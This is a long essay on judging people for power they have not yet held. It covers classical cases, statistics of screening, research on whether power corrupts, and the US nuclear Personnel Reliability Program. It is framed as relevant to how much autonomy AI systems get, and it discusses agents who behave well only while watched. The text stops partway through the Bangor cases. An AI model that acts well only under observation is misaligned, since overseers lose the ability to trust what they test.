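# Vetting people for power they do not yet hold, and what it suggests about AI systems

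## What makes it hard to judge someone for power they have never held?

Vetting means gathering and judging evidence about a person before granting them a position, access or authority. Armed forces vet the crews who handle nuclear weapons, and governments vet officials who will read secrets. Parties and voters assess candidates for head of government less formally. They all want to know about a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A wine glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Similarly, a person can be disposed to abuse a powerful office without ever having held one, and whoever makes the appointment has to guess at this from the person's conduct in less powerful jobs.

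The same question now arises for AI systems. Companies and governments are deciding what access to give them and how much autonomy, meaning how much they may do without a person approving each step. Most of the evidence comes from tests and supervised work, but the decision is about work that nobody will check step by step.

### Creon, Bias and Galba

The Greeks had a proverb that office shows the man. Ancient writers credited it to one or another of the Seven Sages, the half-legendary wise men of early Greece, as O'Sullivan notes in *Sophoclean Logic (Antigone 175–81)* (1990). The best-known version is in Sophocles' *Antigone*. Creon, who has just become king of Thebes, tells the city's elders that nobody can fully know what a man is like, or how sound his judgement is, until he "has been proved by the test of rule and law-giving". Translators disagree about whether the Greek describes a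 test or training. Some say a man is "tried" in office and others say he is "versed" in it, which would make the lines about skill as much as character.

In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Creon says that office tests a ruler's character. He has not passed that test himself, and nobody vetted him, since he holds the throne by kinship. He names the faults he despises in a ruler, which are keeping silent out of fear and putting a friend before the country. By those standards he does rather well, since he denies burial to his own nephew for attacking the city. But he was looking for the wrong faults, and he is ruined by one he did not list, his refusal to listen to his people. When his son reports that the people of Thebes disagree with him, he replies, "Shall Thebes prescribe to me how I must rule?"

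In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle attributes the proverb "rule will show the man" to Bias, one of the Sages, and offers a reason for it. Many people are virtuous in their own affairs but not in their dealings with others. A ruler deals with others all the time, so ruling requires a part of virtue that private life may not. On this account, a good private record can be accurate and still not show whether someone would rule well.

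Galba is a harder case, because he had already held considerable power. He ruled Rome for seven months in AD 68 and 69, until soldiers murdered him. Before that he had earned a high military reputation in Germany, and had governed Africa with moderation and Spain with the same integrity. The historian Tacitus wrote that everyone would have thought Galba fit to be emperor if he had never become one, partly because in dangerous times people mistook his indolence for wisdom. Plutarch's *Life of Galba* adds that his frugality did him credit as a governor but looked like stinginess in an emperor. So Galba need not have hidden anything or changed, because the same habits did harm in his new post. But Tacitus knew how Galba's reign ended, and historians probably judge an emperor more kindly if he survives a mutiny.

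### The ring of Gyges

Plato gives an extreme case of this difficulty in the *Republic*. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges, who found a ring that made him invisible when he turned its setting inward. He used it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving a just man and an unjust man each "licence and power to do whatever he pleases", and predicts that the just man will end up doing what the unjust man does. Glaucon does not believe this himself. As a teaching edition of Plato explains, he wants Socrates to show him what is wrong with it.

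Plato's Glaucon then makes an argument that matters more for vetting. To find out whether a man is really just, he says, one would have to strip him of his reputation for justice. That reputation brings honours and rewards, and as long as it does, nobody can tell whether he acts for the sake of justice or for the rewards.

Anyone who vets people has to predict how they will act with much power and no supervision from how they acted with little power under supervision. An honest clerk and a clerk who has merely worked out that stealing is not worth the risk in this office will leave nearly the same record. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95 in 100 honest people get through ten years in a closely watched post without a black mark, and that 90 in 100 calculating people do too. An employer who began by thinking the two types equally likely should, after seeing a clean record, put the chance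 of honesty at 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent, little more than a point higher than before. A black mark would move the estimate further, down to 5/(5 + 10), or one third, which is a reason for vetters to spend so much of their time looking for black marks.

If Glaucon's prediction were true, vetting would be pointless, because there would be no better candidates to find. Vetting assumes that people would behave differently from one another with the ring, and that some sign of this difference appears in how they live without it. A person can easily accept the first assumption and doubt the second.

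### Three ways to be wrong about a good record

Sometimes a person has never had occasion to show how they would use power. Plutarch, in the *Comparison of Demosthenes and Cicero*, writes that power "rouses every passion and uncovers every baseness", but that Demosthenes, the great Athenian orator, never gave this proof of himself. He held no conspicuous office and did not even command the force he had raised against Philip of Macedon. Cicero, by contrast, governed a province at a time when Roman governors plundered openly, and he refused the money that a neighbouring king pressed on him. For Demosthenes, Plutarch has only lesser evidence, and it is not encouraging. Demosthenes was convicted of taking money and could not be indifferent to presents from kings.

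Candidates sometimes hide how they would use power. Donne's *Tacitus* quotes the Roman historian's summary of the emperor Tiberius, who behaved admirably as a private man and under Augustus, then kept feigning virtue well into his own reign. Particular people restrained him. While his mother lived, he was a mixture of good and bad. While he loved or feared Sejanus, his powerful minister, people already hated him for his cruelty, but he indulged his other vices in secret. He did entirely as he liked only after the last of these people had gone. If that is right, Tiberius held supreme power for years while still behaving in some respects like a man under observation, so even his time in the highest office had not fully shown what he would do without restraint.

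People also sometimes change after gaining power. In *Sulla*, Plutarch writes that the general who made himself dictator of Rome had been merry from his youth and easily moved to tears of pity. Sulla used his early successes moderately, but then he filled the city with murders, some of them merely to oblige his friends. Plutarch contrasts him with Marius, who was harsh from the start and was made harsher by power. People can also change for the better. Tacitus said that Vespasian was the first emperor who became better in power.

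These are different failures, but they often can't be told apart, even in hindsight. Plutarch asks whether Sulla's nature changed or whether authority revealed a baseness already there, and leaves the question for some other treatise. Tiberius looks like a dissembler in the obituary, but Tacitus, in *The Annals*, also describes nine tranquil years after which "suddenly fortune deranged everything" and the emperor became a cruel tyrant, which sounds more like change. Creon is sure that office reveals character. He says a ruler whom fear silences "is and has long been" a coward, and O'Sullivan compares the phrase with a line of Euripides about something that has long been true but that the speaker only now realises.

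These problems need different remedies. If a candidate has had no occasion to show how they would use power, an institution can create one by giving them a little and watching what they do. If the candidate is hiding what they are like, this works only if they don't know when they are being tested or can't keep up the act for the whole trial. Whether power itself changes people has to be settled by evidence rather than anecdotes. If it does, even complete knowledge of the candidate today would not fully predict how they will act once appointed, so someone has to keep watching them afterward.

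### What an institution can learn from its own choices

In an invented example, 100 people apply over the years to volunteer at a charity, each to run a local branch and handle its money alone. Ten of them would steal. Researchers call that 10 per cent the base rate, the share of a group that has the trait or commits the act in question. The charity cannot tell who the ten are, so it rings each applicant's former employer and admits only people with a good reference. The reference is the predictor, the measure taken beforehand, and theft in the job is the criterion, the later conduct the charity wants to forecast.

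| | Good reference: admitted | Poor reference: rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steal | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Would not steal | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

A "positive" here is a sign of thieving, so the 18 honest people the charity turns away are false positives and the four thieves it lets in are false negatives. The check is decent, since it catches six in ten thieves and clears eight in ten honest people. But three quarters of the people it rejects are honest, because honest applicants outnumber thieves nine to one. The proportion would be far higher for an act as rare as spying. If the charity asked for two good references instead of one, it would admit fewer thieves but turn away more honest people. Whether that is better depends on how much harm someone wrongly admitted could do, which is far greater with nuclear weapons than with petty cash.

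The charity never sees this table, only its 76 volunteers and four thefts, a rate of about 5 per cent. It can't tell that the references nearly halved the rate of theft, because another charity with only five thieves in every hundred applicants could choose its volunteers by tossing a coin and see about the same result. This is the selective labels problem. Organisations see how people behave in a job only if those people got the job, so they never learn how the others would have behaved. One solution is to deliberately admit some applicants with poor references and count the thefts. A charity might just be able to bear the losses, but nobody will propose this for missile crews.

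It is also easy to speak confidently about how someone would handle power they have never held, because no one can check the claim. When the legate Fabius Valens urged the general Vitellius to seize the Roman throne, he told him that Verginius, another general, had been right to hesitate and would have been unequal to the empire had he accepted it. Valens had a motive to say this, since he wanted a revolt, and no one could prove him wrong because Verginius never reigned. Tacitus's line about Galba suggests that an untested reputation can also be too favorable. If someone else had become emperor, Galba would have kept his reputation, and Romans might have regretted passing him over.

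### Selection and control

Suppose the charity now audits every branch each month, and the thefts stop. The references had nothing to do with it, but a visitor who saw only the clean accounts might well admire the charity's judgement of character. Selection determines who gets power, while control means limiting, watching, rewarding or removing those who have it. Both can produce good conduct, so we can't tell from the number of scandals alone how much each contributed.

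*Federalist 57* (1788), one of the essays urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution, argues that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom to discern the common good and the virtue to pursue it. It should then take "the most effectual precautions for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. Those precautions would be unnecessary if well-chosen rulers always stayed virtuous in power. The essay responds to the charge that the new House of Representatives would draw its members from a class with little sympathy for ordinary people. Much of its answer concerns controls on members in office, who would serve short terms, face frequent elections and live under the laws they made.

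Elections let voters both select good politicians and punish bad ones, and the political scientist James Fearon asked whether they can do both well. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), he calls a person accountable to someone else when he has an understood duty to act for them and they can reward or punish him. On that view, a vote is a sanction, and politicians who govern badly lose their seats. But if politicians differ in ability or honesty, a voter who looks ahead will choose whichever candidate seems likely to govern better next, since last term's misconduct is already over. If an incumbent who shirked still seems the better prospect, the sensible vote is to keep him, and he can count on that. Voters who are good at selecting politicians may therefore be less able to deter misconduct by threatening to punish it.

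The conflict is not inevitable. If politicians differ mainly in whether temptation moves them at all, then misconduct in office is also the best available sign of a bad type, and voting the offender out serves both to deter misconduct and to select better politicians. We can only tell which of these an election has been doing when the controls change, as they do in an official's last permitted term, when there is no further election to fear. If officials govern markedly worse in that term, the threat of losing office was probably what kept them honest, but if they govern about as well as before, it probably was not.

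## How well does earlier conduct predict conduct in power?

Most of what researchers know about judging people in advance comes from ordinary hiring, where firms test or interview applicants and later rate their work. Psychologists call the correlation between the scores and the later ratings a validity coefficient. It is 0 if the scores are unrelated to the ratings and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The best single methods reach about 0.4.

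### What a correlation of 0.4 buys

Suppose scores and later performance both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.4. If an employer picks two applicants at random, the higher scorer will be the better worker about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But if the employer hires only the top tenth of scorers, the average recruit will outperform about three quarters of all applicants.

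Suppose a vetter has 1,000 applicants and wants to keep out the ten who would behave worst. Rejecting the 100 lowest scorers will catch about four of those ten. The other six or so will get in, and about 96 of the rejected applicants will not have been among the worst ten. So a method can be worth paying for when a firm hires sales staff but still be a weak defence against a rare disaster.

Psychologists used to have more confidence in their selection methods. The standard summary, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998, gave several methods validity coefficients above 0.5. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined the evidence and lowered many of the figures by 0.1 to 0.2.

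| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for all) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
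| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The old figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected them. Firms see the performance only of people they hired (the selective labels problem), and those people's scores usually vary less than all applicants' scores. This narrower range shrinks the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers scale it back up to estimate the correlation among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if a firm hires the top half of scorers on a test, the right correction raises the correlation by 67 per cent. But in about four in five studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees, whom the firm had hired on other grounds. Their scores vary nearly as much as applicants' do, so the right correction is usually less than 10 per cent. Researchers had been applying the large correction to these studies too.

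Other psychologists, including Oh, Le and Roth, have objected that the range can also narrow a good deal among existing employees. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Design of Selection Systems in Light of New Findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues reply that this happens only if the firm hired very selectively with a method much like the new test, which they think is rare. They also stress that results vary widely between studies. For structured interviews, the middle 80 per cent of coefficients run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an institution can't assume that its own interviews will match the average of 0.42. A battery of six methods predicts better, with a coefficient of about 0.61 on the new figures.

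These numbers are less reassuring when the job is a position of power, for two reasons. The methods that predict best mostly sample the job itself, by asking people to do some of the work or describe how they handled something similar, but nobody can try out being emperor beforehand. The numbers also measure how well each method predicts overall job performance, which isn't the same as refraining from abuse. Sackett and colleagues distinguish what people can do at full effort from what they typically do. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers carry out set tasks, such as mending a broken radio, while an observer ticked off each step. Most soldiers presumably tried their best for the short time someone was watching, but anyone choosing a person for high office cares more about how that person will typically behave over the following years.

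### Spies, managers and police officers

During the Second World War the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the forerunner of the CIA, had to choose people for secret work that few of them had done before. It asked psychologists and psychiatrists to design a programme to assess how candidates would cope in the field. Their book about the programme, *Assessment of Men* (1948), devotes nearly sixty pages to evaluating their own work. *Factors Underlying the Psychological and Behavioral Characteristics of Office of Strategic Services Candidates*, a modern reanalysis, relies on the only complete set of final ratings that survives, which covers 133 people. Such ratings can show how the assessors' judgements fit together, but testing whether the judgements were right would take a record of what each person went on to do.

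Better figures exist for the civilian version of the method, the assessment centre, where trained assessors watch candidates work through exercises that imitate a job. Employers use it mostly for managers. Sackett and colleagues first put its validity at 0.29, then raised it to 0.33 because ratings of managers' performance turned out to be less reliable than they had assumed. So a careful simulation of a job predicts performance about as well as other work samples, but less well than a good structured interview.

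Firms have usually watched someone in a lesser job before deciding whether to promote them. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011. Workers who sold twice as much as otherwise similar colleagues were about a third more likely to be promoted in any given month. To assess the new managers, Benson and colleagues compared how much the same subordinates sold under different managers. Subordinates sold about 6 per cent less under managers who had themselves sold twice as much before promotion.

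The correlation behind this is weak, at about −0.13, and it comes only from people whom the firms chose to promote. Mediocre sellers who were promoted anyway probably had some other talent, so the comparison may make mediocre sellers in general look like better managers than they would be. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who had only just won promotion. In some months a firm promotes more people than usual, and a few of them would have been passed over in a month with fewer promotions. Among these people, too, the strong sellers made worse managers. Benson and colleagues estimate that firms could have raised the quality of their managers by 30 per cent by choosing only for managerial ability. How often a worker had shared credit for sales with colleagues helped to predict that ability.

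The firms may have had good reason to promote this way, since the prospect of promotion encourages everyone else to sell. Still, although their sales records were accurate, higher sales predicted slightly worse performance in the new job because it needed different qualities. Similarly, Galba's frugality suited a governor but not an emperor.

Records predict better when the job stays the same. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) used Chicago Police Department files for 2010 to 2018, covering 12,000 to 13,000 officers a year. The study trained a machine-learning model on up to five years of each officer's complaints, uses of force, arrests and attendance to forecast misconduct over the next two years. For on-duty misconduct, it counted only complaints that investigators upheld. Given one officer who later had such a complaint upheld and one who did not,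 the model ranked the first as riskier about 75 per cent of the time.

The riskiest 1 per cent of officers, about 120 people, were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit misconduct on duty. But only 12.3 per cent of them did so within two years, so a chief who dismissed all 120 would have removed about 15 future offenders and 105 others. The riskiest 5 per cent included 22 per cent of the officers who offended. Most misconduct came from officers whose records looked fairly ordinary, because there were so many of them.

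A plain count of past complaints had much of the full model's predictive power. A series of minor complaints was a better warning than a single serious one, and complaints that investigators had not upheld still helped to predict later ones that they did uphold. Some of the complaints that weren't upheld must have been unfounded, so vetters who use them will penalise some people for things they didn't do.

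Police files also miss a lot of misconduct. Chicago upheld only about 3 per cent of on-duty complaints, and officers with friends in the department might have escaped more often, in which case the model would partly be predicting who had friends. Stoddard and colleagues could test this because the city began upholding more complaints in 2017, probably as a result of body cameras and better investigations. They trained one model on the older records and another on the newer ones. The model trained on the older records missed a group of officers who went on to offend at a rate of 22 per cent, compared with an average of 2.9 per cent. But the older records still helped identify other dangerous officers, since those whom both models flagged offended at a rate of 27 per cent.

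When Chicago officers moved to another district, the number of allegations against them did not change, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's brief *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2018). This is decent evidence that the allegations reflect a lasting disposition in the officers rather than rough districts. But these officers already had a badge and a gun, so the research tests how well conduct in power predicts later conduct with the same power, which is an easier problem than the one most vetters face.

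### Four accounts of what power does

People usually take Lord Acton's remark that "power tends to corrupt" to mean that power changes people. If so, people randomly chosen to lead in an experiment should start to behave worse, and good character should do little to prevent it. Plutarch wondered whether power had instead revealed what the Roman dictator Sulla was already like. On that view, power should widen the differences in how people behave, with selfish people taking more and decent people behaving as well as before, or better.

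Power may only give people opportunity. A leader would then take more because there is more to take, and would have done the same earlier, given the same chance. If so, misconduct should rise as soon as the opportunity appears and fall when it ends. Power may also attract people who were already worse than average. In that case, leaders picked by lot should behave no worse than anyone else, and changing the rewards of office should change who seeks it.

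More than one of these explanations can be true at once. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014), a review, cites evidence that power profoundly changes people and evidence that it frees them to express themselves. Researchers need to assign power at random to separate attraction from the other explanations, which is easy in a laboratory and nearly impossible elsewhere.

### Experiments that hand out power

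David Kipnis ran an early experiment of this kind in 1972 with 28 business students, who each supervised workers in a simulated job. Half of them could give raises, transfer workers and use other official powers, and the rest could only persuade. The supervisors with powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in 32 of these attempts, or 16 per cent. The others always relied on persuasion because they had no other means, so this difference is largely due to opportunity. Kipnis also found that supervisors with powers thought less of their workers and took more of the credit for their workers' achievements. That looks more like a change in the people themselves, though there were only 14 supervisors in each group. In a later pilot of the same exercise, participants hardly used their powers.

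The best-known evidence that power reveals character comes from *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012), which reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Both examined moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behavior in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behavior in people with a strong one. DeCelles and colleagues attribute this to attention, since feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation and made the others less alert to it. We would expect these results if power reveals character, but the research studied the feeling of power, which may differ from having it.

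In the first experiment of *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader decided anonymously how to split real money with followers in the same room. Leaders could keep a default split, give up a little to make it more equal, or take more for themselves, which cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders had one follower and others had three, and some had a fourth option that paid them far more at the followers' expense. With one follower and three options, about 39 per cent of leaders chose a selfish option. Adding either more followers or the fourth option raised this to about 60 per cent, and adding both raised it to 78 per cent.

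The second experiment is more relevant to vetting, because Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks before anyone had power. On the day of the experiment, they asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. They announced this result, then made 168 of the students leaders for 15 rounds. Each leader began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers, and after another five, the same 72 could also choose the very selfish option.

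Nearly all of the leaders had condemned the selfish option beforehand. Among those who had, 47 per cent of the leaders whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, and the link was about as strong as the better coefficients in hiring. But honesty did not slow the decline in behaviour once power grew. Leaders with high testosterone, measured from saliva, declined more than twice as steeply as leaders with low levels.

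Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, and that honest people are not immune. But it is hard to tell whether power changed the leaders or only gave them more opportunity. Their behaviour worsened only slightly when they gained followers, by an amount that could have been chance, and much more when a very selfish option became available. That option offered three times the profit of the ordinary selfish one, and a leader could refuse the smaller profit but accept the larger one without having changed. The extra followers also spread the harm. A leader now gained 50 points by taking 20 from each of three people instead of 60 from one, which the same person may have minded less. Removing the leaders' extra power later would have helped to separate the two explanations, because behaviour that reflected only opportunity should have recovered at once.

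This result also seems to conflict with that of DeCelles and colleagues, who found that whether power makes someone behave better or worse depends on their moral identity. Honesty is a different trait, so the two results could both be right. With only 72 leaders gaining power, Bendahan and colleagues could also have missed a modest protective effect of honesty. Their study is stronger evidence that power worsens conduct on average than that it worsens conduct equally for honest and dishonest people.

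### Indian politicians

Indian candidates have to disclose their assets each time they stand for election. In *The Private Returns to Public Office*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) used these disclosures to compare winners of state elections with the runners-up. According to an earlier version of the paper, they looked at pairs who had contested the same seat and both stood again, so that they could measure how each candidate's wealth had changed. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 per cent a year faster. The gap remained in close elections, where the result is close to random and the two candidates were presumably similar. The Association for Democratic Reforms, an Indian group that campaigns for cleaner elections, reports a similar estimate of 4 to 6 per cent from the political scientist Rikhil Bhavnani.

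The attraction account can't explain this gap, because the winner and the loser both wanted the seat. People who stand for office may still be greedier than people who don't, but a comparison between candidates can't show that. The gap was larger in more corrupt states and among ministers, who have more influence to sell, and this fits the opportunity account best. The figures measure corruption only indirectly, since they come from what politicians declare and some winners may have grown richer honestly. They also leave out anyone who did not stand again.

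The same three economists later found evidence that the rewards of office do affect who wants it. Their *Financial Disclosure and Political Selection* (2019) uses the fact that Indian states hold elections in different years, so the disclosure rules reached some politicians before others. After disclosure, the share of incumbents who left rose by 13 percentage points, and those who stayed became more likely to win. Perhaps the politicians with the most to hide were the most likely to leave, though some may have just disliked publishing their finances.

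### How far to trust the laboratory

Many psychologists have studied power by asking people to remember a time when they had power over someone, rather than giving them any, and then observing how they behave. This method is called priming. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers et al., 2010) reported five studies of moral double standards. In the first, powerful participants condemned other people's cheating more than powerless participants did, but cheated more themselves. Diederik Stapel, a coauthor, was later exposed for fabricating data in other research, although Lammers has said that the investigating committee cleared this paper.

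Priming has not held up well. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies, and in the first two, priming did not even make people feel more powerful. An atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one attempt to repeat a study of how power affects people who are torn over a decision, and it failed. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see and go along with it, as Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Problem of Demand Effects in Power Studies*. Another paper by Lammers and colleagues finds that priming works better on people who can easily recall having had power, and suggests that some failed replications used people who could not. That may be right, but defenders of priming could also use it to explain away future failures.

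Some findings also complicate Acton's remark. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power lied more to promote themselves. *Power Corrupts, but Control Doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes antisocial behaviour only to power over others.

Experiments with real money, like those of Bendahan and colleagues, avoid the main weakness of priming, but they still involve students in their early twenties who briefly hold power over anonymous fellow students. The first experiment took about 15 minutes, including the briefing. Leaders earned about $12 to $21 in the first experiment and $35 to $98 in the second, and they could not be punished or found out. Small stakes might exaggerate the effect of power, because people may treat a selfish choice as part of a game. Small stakes might also hide the effect, because someone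 who behaves well when $50 is at stake has not faced the temptations of a minister. The Indian studies have realistic stakes but provide little evidence about what people were thinking.

### What each account means for a vetter

Vetting could still be worthwhile even if power changes people. In the second Swiss experiment, the honest leaders behaved better at first and did not clearly get worse any faster than the dishonest ones, so they would probably still have behaved better at the end. But an institution would have to keep watching even the people it was surest about, and might want to limit how long anyone holds power.

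If power reveals what people are already like, careful vetting is more useful, provided vetters examine the right conduct. As Glaucon's argument implied, a spotless record in a closely supervised job is weak evidence. Vetters would learn more from how a candidate treated people who could do nothing for them, or handled money that nobody was counting. Questionnaires on honesty or moral identity are harder to rely on in vetting. The Swiss students answered theirs anonymously and had nothing to gain by lying, but a candidate for a missile crew has a reason to lie and knows which answers to give.

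If power leads to misconduct mainly by providing the opportunity, it matters less whom an institution chooses, and money for vetting is better spent on auditors. A reformer who replaced every minister in a corrupt Indian state with the runner-up from the last election should then expect the new ministers to get rich at about the same rate as the old ones.

If power attracts the wrong people, even a vetter with perfect judgement can only pick the best of those who applied. An institution could then approach people who had not thought of applying, or make the job less appealing to those who want it for the wrong reasons. India's disclosure rules may have made office less appealing to some of these people without anyone having to judge a politician's character.

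## How do nuclear reliability programmes screen people, and what have they caught and missed?

In the late 1950s an American sergeant at RAF Sculthorpe, an air base in the east of England, held a pistol to a nuclear bomb before eventually giving himself up. At the time the US Air Force had no special programme to check the mental state of people who worked with nuclear weapons. Eli Flyer, an Air Force psychologist, worked on the screening that grew into the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which the US military uses to certify and monitor these people.

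*Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) describes a committee of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists whom the Air Force consulted in 1957 and 1958. The committee concluded that screening might make an unauthorised launch less likely, but that human fallibility made it impossible to safeguard every act involving a nuclear weapon.

### Getting in

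The current rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022). People in "critical" posts, such as missile officers, bomber pilots and submarine captains, have both access to the weapons and technical knowledge of them. People in "controlled" posts, such as crane operators and many guards, have access but not the technical knowledge. In each unit, one certifying official, usually the commander, decides who is reliable enough.

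The official starts with the background investigation for the candidate's security clearance, which must normally be less than five years old. Critical posts need Top Secret eligibility and controlled posts need Secret. Medical staff then read the candidate's health records and tell the official about anything that might affect reliability. They examine the candidate only if the records are inadequate. The official also reads the personnel file, considers what people on the base know about the candidate's conduct, and then interviews the candidate in person. Candidates also take a drug test and must show that they could become good at the technical work.

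The official looks for someone dependable, alert, emotionally stable and loyal, with sound judgement and a positive attitude to nuclear weapons duty. The manual lists warning signs such as debts, crimes and heavy drinking, and circumstances that might excuse each one, but it leaves the decision to the official's "overall common sense judgment". A few things disqualify a candidate automatically, including drug dealing and ever having used a drug that can cause flashbacks. Losing the official's confidence is also enough to disqualify someone.

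This method is not especially strong by the standards of ordinary hiring. The manual sets out what the official should explain in the interview but doesn't supply planned questions, which make interviews more useful, and candidates can't try out the job beforehand.

Under the manual, the military handles its doubts about newcomers partly by restricting whom they can work with. If a unit needs someone before the background investigation is finished, the official can grant interim certification, but two people with interim certification may not work together as a two-person team.

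### Staying in

Certifying officials must observe programme members frequently. Members agree to let officials see their medical, police and credit records, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and people in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

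The services add their own rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) is a 68-page manual. In July 2025 the Department of the Navy (2025) told its commands to drug-test everyone within the 120 days before they first join the programme, instead of the previous 30, and to test all military members at least once a year afterwards. Anyone who tests positive is removed from nuclear duty during the investigation, and is permanently barred from the programme if investigators confirm unlawful use.

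Under the Department of Defense manual, an official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for three months and extend the suspension to a year. Decertification withdraws the person's approval altogether and goes on their permanent record. The official has to give reasons in writing within 15 working days, and a more senior officer has to agree. People can ask to come back if the problem has gone away. Someone who lost certification because of alcohol, for example, must first complete treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation.

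The Energy Department, whose staff and contractors build, dismantle and transport the weapons, has its own Human Reliability Program, with closer psychological screening. A psychologist tests and interviews every candidate before certification, interviews them again each year, and usually repeats the test every third year. Certification lasts 12 months, and a supervisor, a doctor, a manager and the department's security staff must each review the person again before it is renewed.

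Abrams, a Stanford physician, wanted the military to do something similar. He proposed that a doctor examine every candidate, that all of them take a standard psychological test, and that outside psychiatrists monitor them afterwards. He also pointed out that the doctors reviewing candidates often didn't know what the job was, because it was secret.

Psychological tests would probably have caught some people but wrongly flagged many others. Abrams cites an estimate that about 3 in 1,000 members of the armed forces become psychotic each year. Suppose a test flags 80% of the people who will become psychotic within a year and 10% of everyone else. Of 10,000 recruits, it would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 997. A psychologist could interview everyone flagged, as the Energy Department's programme allows, but a commander who simply rejected them all would lose about a tenth of the recruits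 to keep out 24.

### Were there 1,900 unstable people?

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the fullest public figures, which come from the Defense Department's annual reports. In 1975 the military decertified 5,128 of the programme's 119,625 members, or 4.3 per cent. In 1990 it decertified 1,900 of 66,510, or 2.9 per cent. The programme probably shrank because the military had fewer weapons and storage sites and had replaced some of the guards with alarms.

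| Reason for decertification | People, 1975–1990 |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits that made the person unreliable | 13,413 |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

Abrams infers from the 1990 figure that there were "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" in the nuclear forces at any one time. This doesn't follow, because 1,900 is the number removed over a whole year. The number serving on a given day depends on how long people stayed after becoming unreliable. It would have been about 475 if they typically stayed for three months, and 3,800 if they stayed for two years.

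Many of the people removed were not unstable. Some were careless or had a bad attitude, and psychiatric or behavioural problems accounted for only about 27 per cent of removals in 1990, or roughly 510 people. But the figures also leave out everyone whose problems nobody noticed, so the true number of unstable people could have been well below or well above 1,900.

Abrams calculated in an earlier paper that the share of people who passed the initial screening but later turned out to be unacceptable was much higher than the annual removal rate of 4 or 5 per cent. Between 1975 and 1984 the programme had about 112,000 members on average and removed about 5,100 a year. If people typically stayed for four years, about 28,000 joined each year, and about 18 per cent of them would eventually lose their certification. If they stayed for two years, the share would be 9 per cent.

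It is hard to say whether a removal is a success or a failure. Suppose a commander removes a missile technician in his third year for using cocaine. The monitoring worked, at least eventually. The screening failed if he was already using cocaine when he joined, but it could not have caught him if he started in his second year. The annual reports count both cases in the same way.

The fall in removals during the 1980s also has several possible explanations. Abrams thinks the main cause was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, rather than better selection or less scrutiny by commanders. The reasons for removal support his view, since drug cases fell considerably while alcohol cases rose. If commanders had become lax, we would expect both to have fallen. So the clearest improvement in the programme's record probably came from urine tests, which also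 deterred drug use, and not from better judgements of character.

A better evaluation would have to check how many of the people removed had shown warning signs before they were admitted. In 1986, Abrams knew of no independent evaluation of the programme and could not tell whether the military had ever done one itself.

### A year at Bangor

The Bangor submarine base in Washington State had about 5,000 servicemen in 1990, 1,024 of them in the PRP, and they handled some 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams describes four cases connected with the base between January 1989 and January 1990. All four men had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing that might have disqualified them.

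Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, killed himself while on guard at the base's missile facility. For several weeks he had talked about suicide, hurt himself, and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. If anyone had reported this, he would have lost his certification, and he might have received help.

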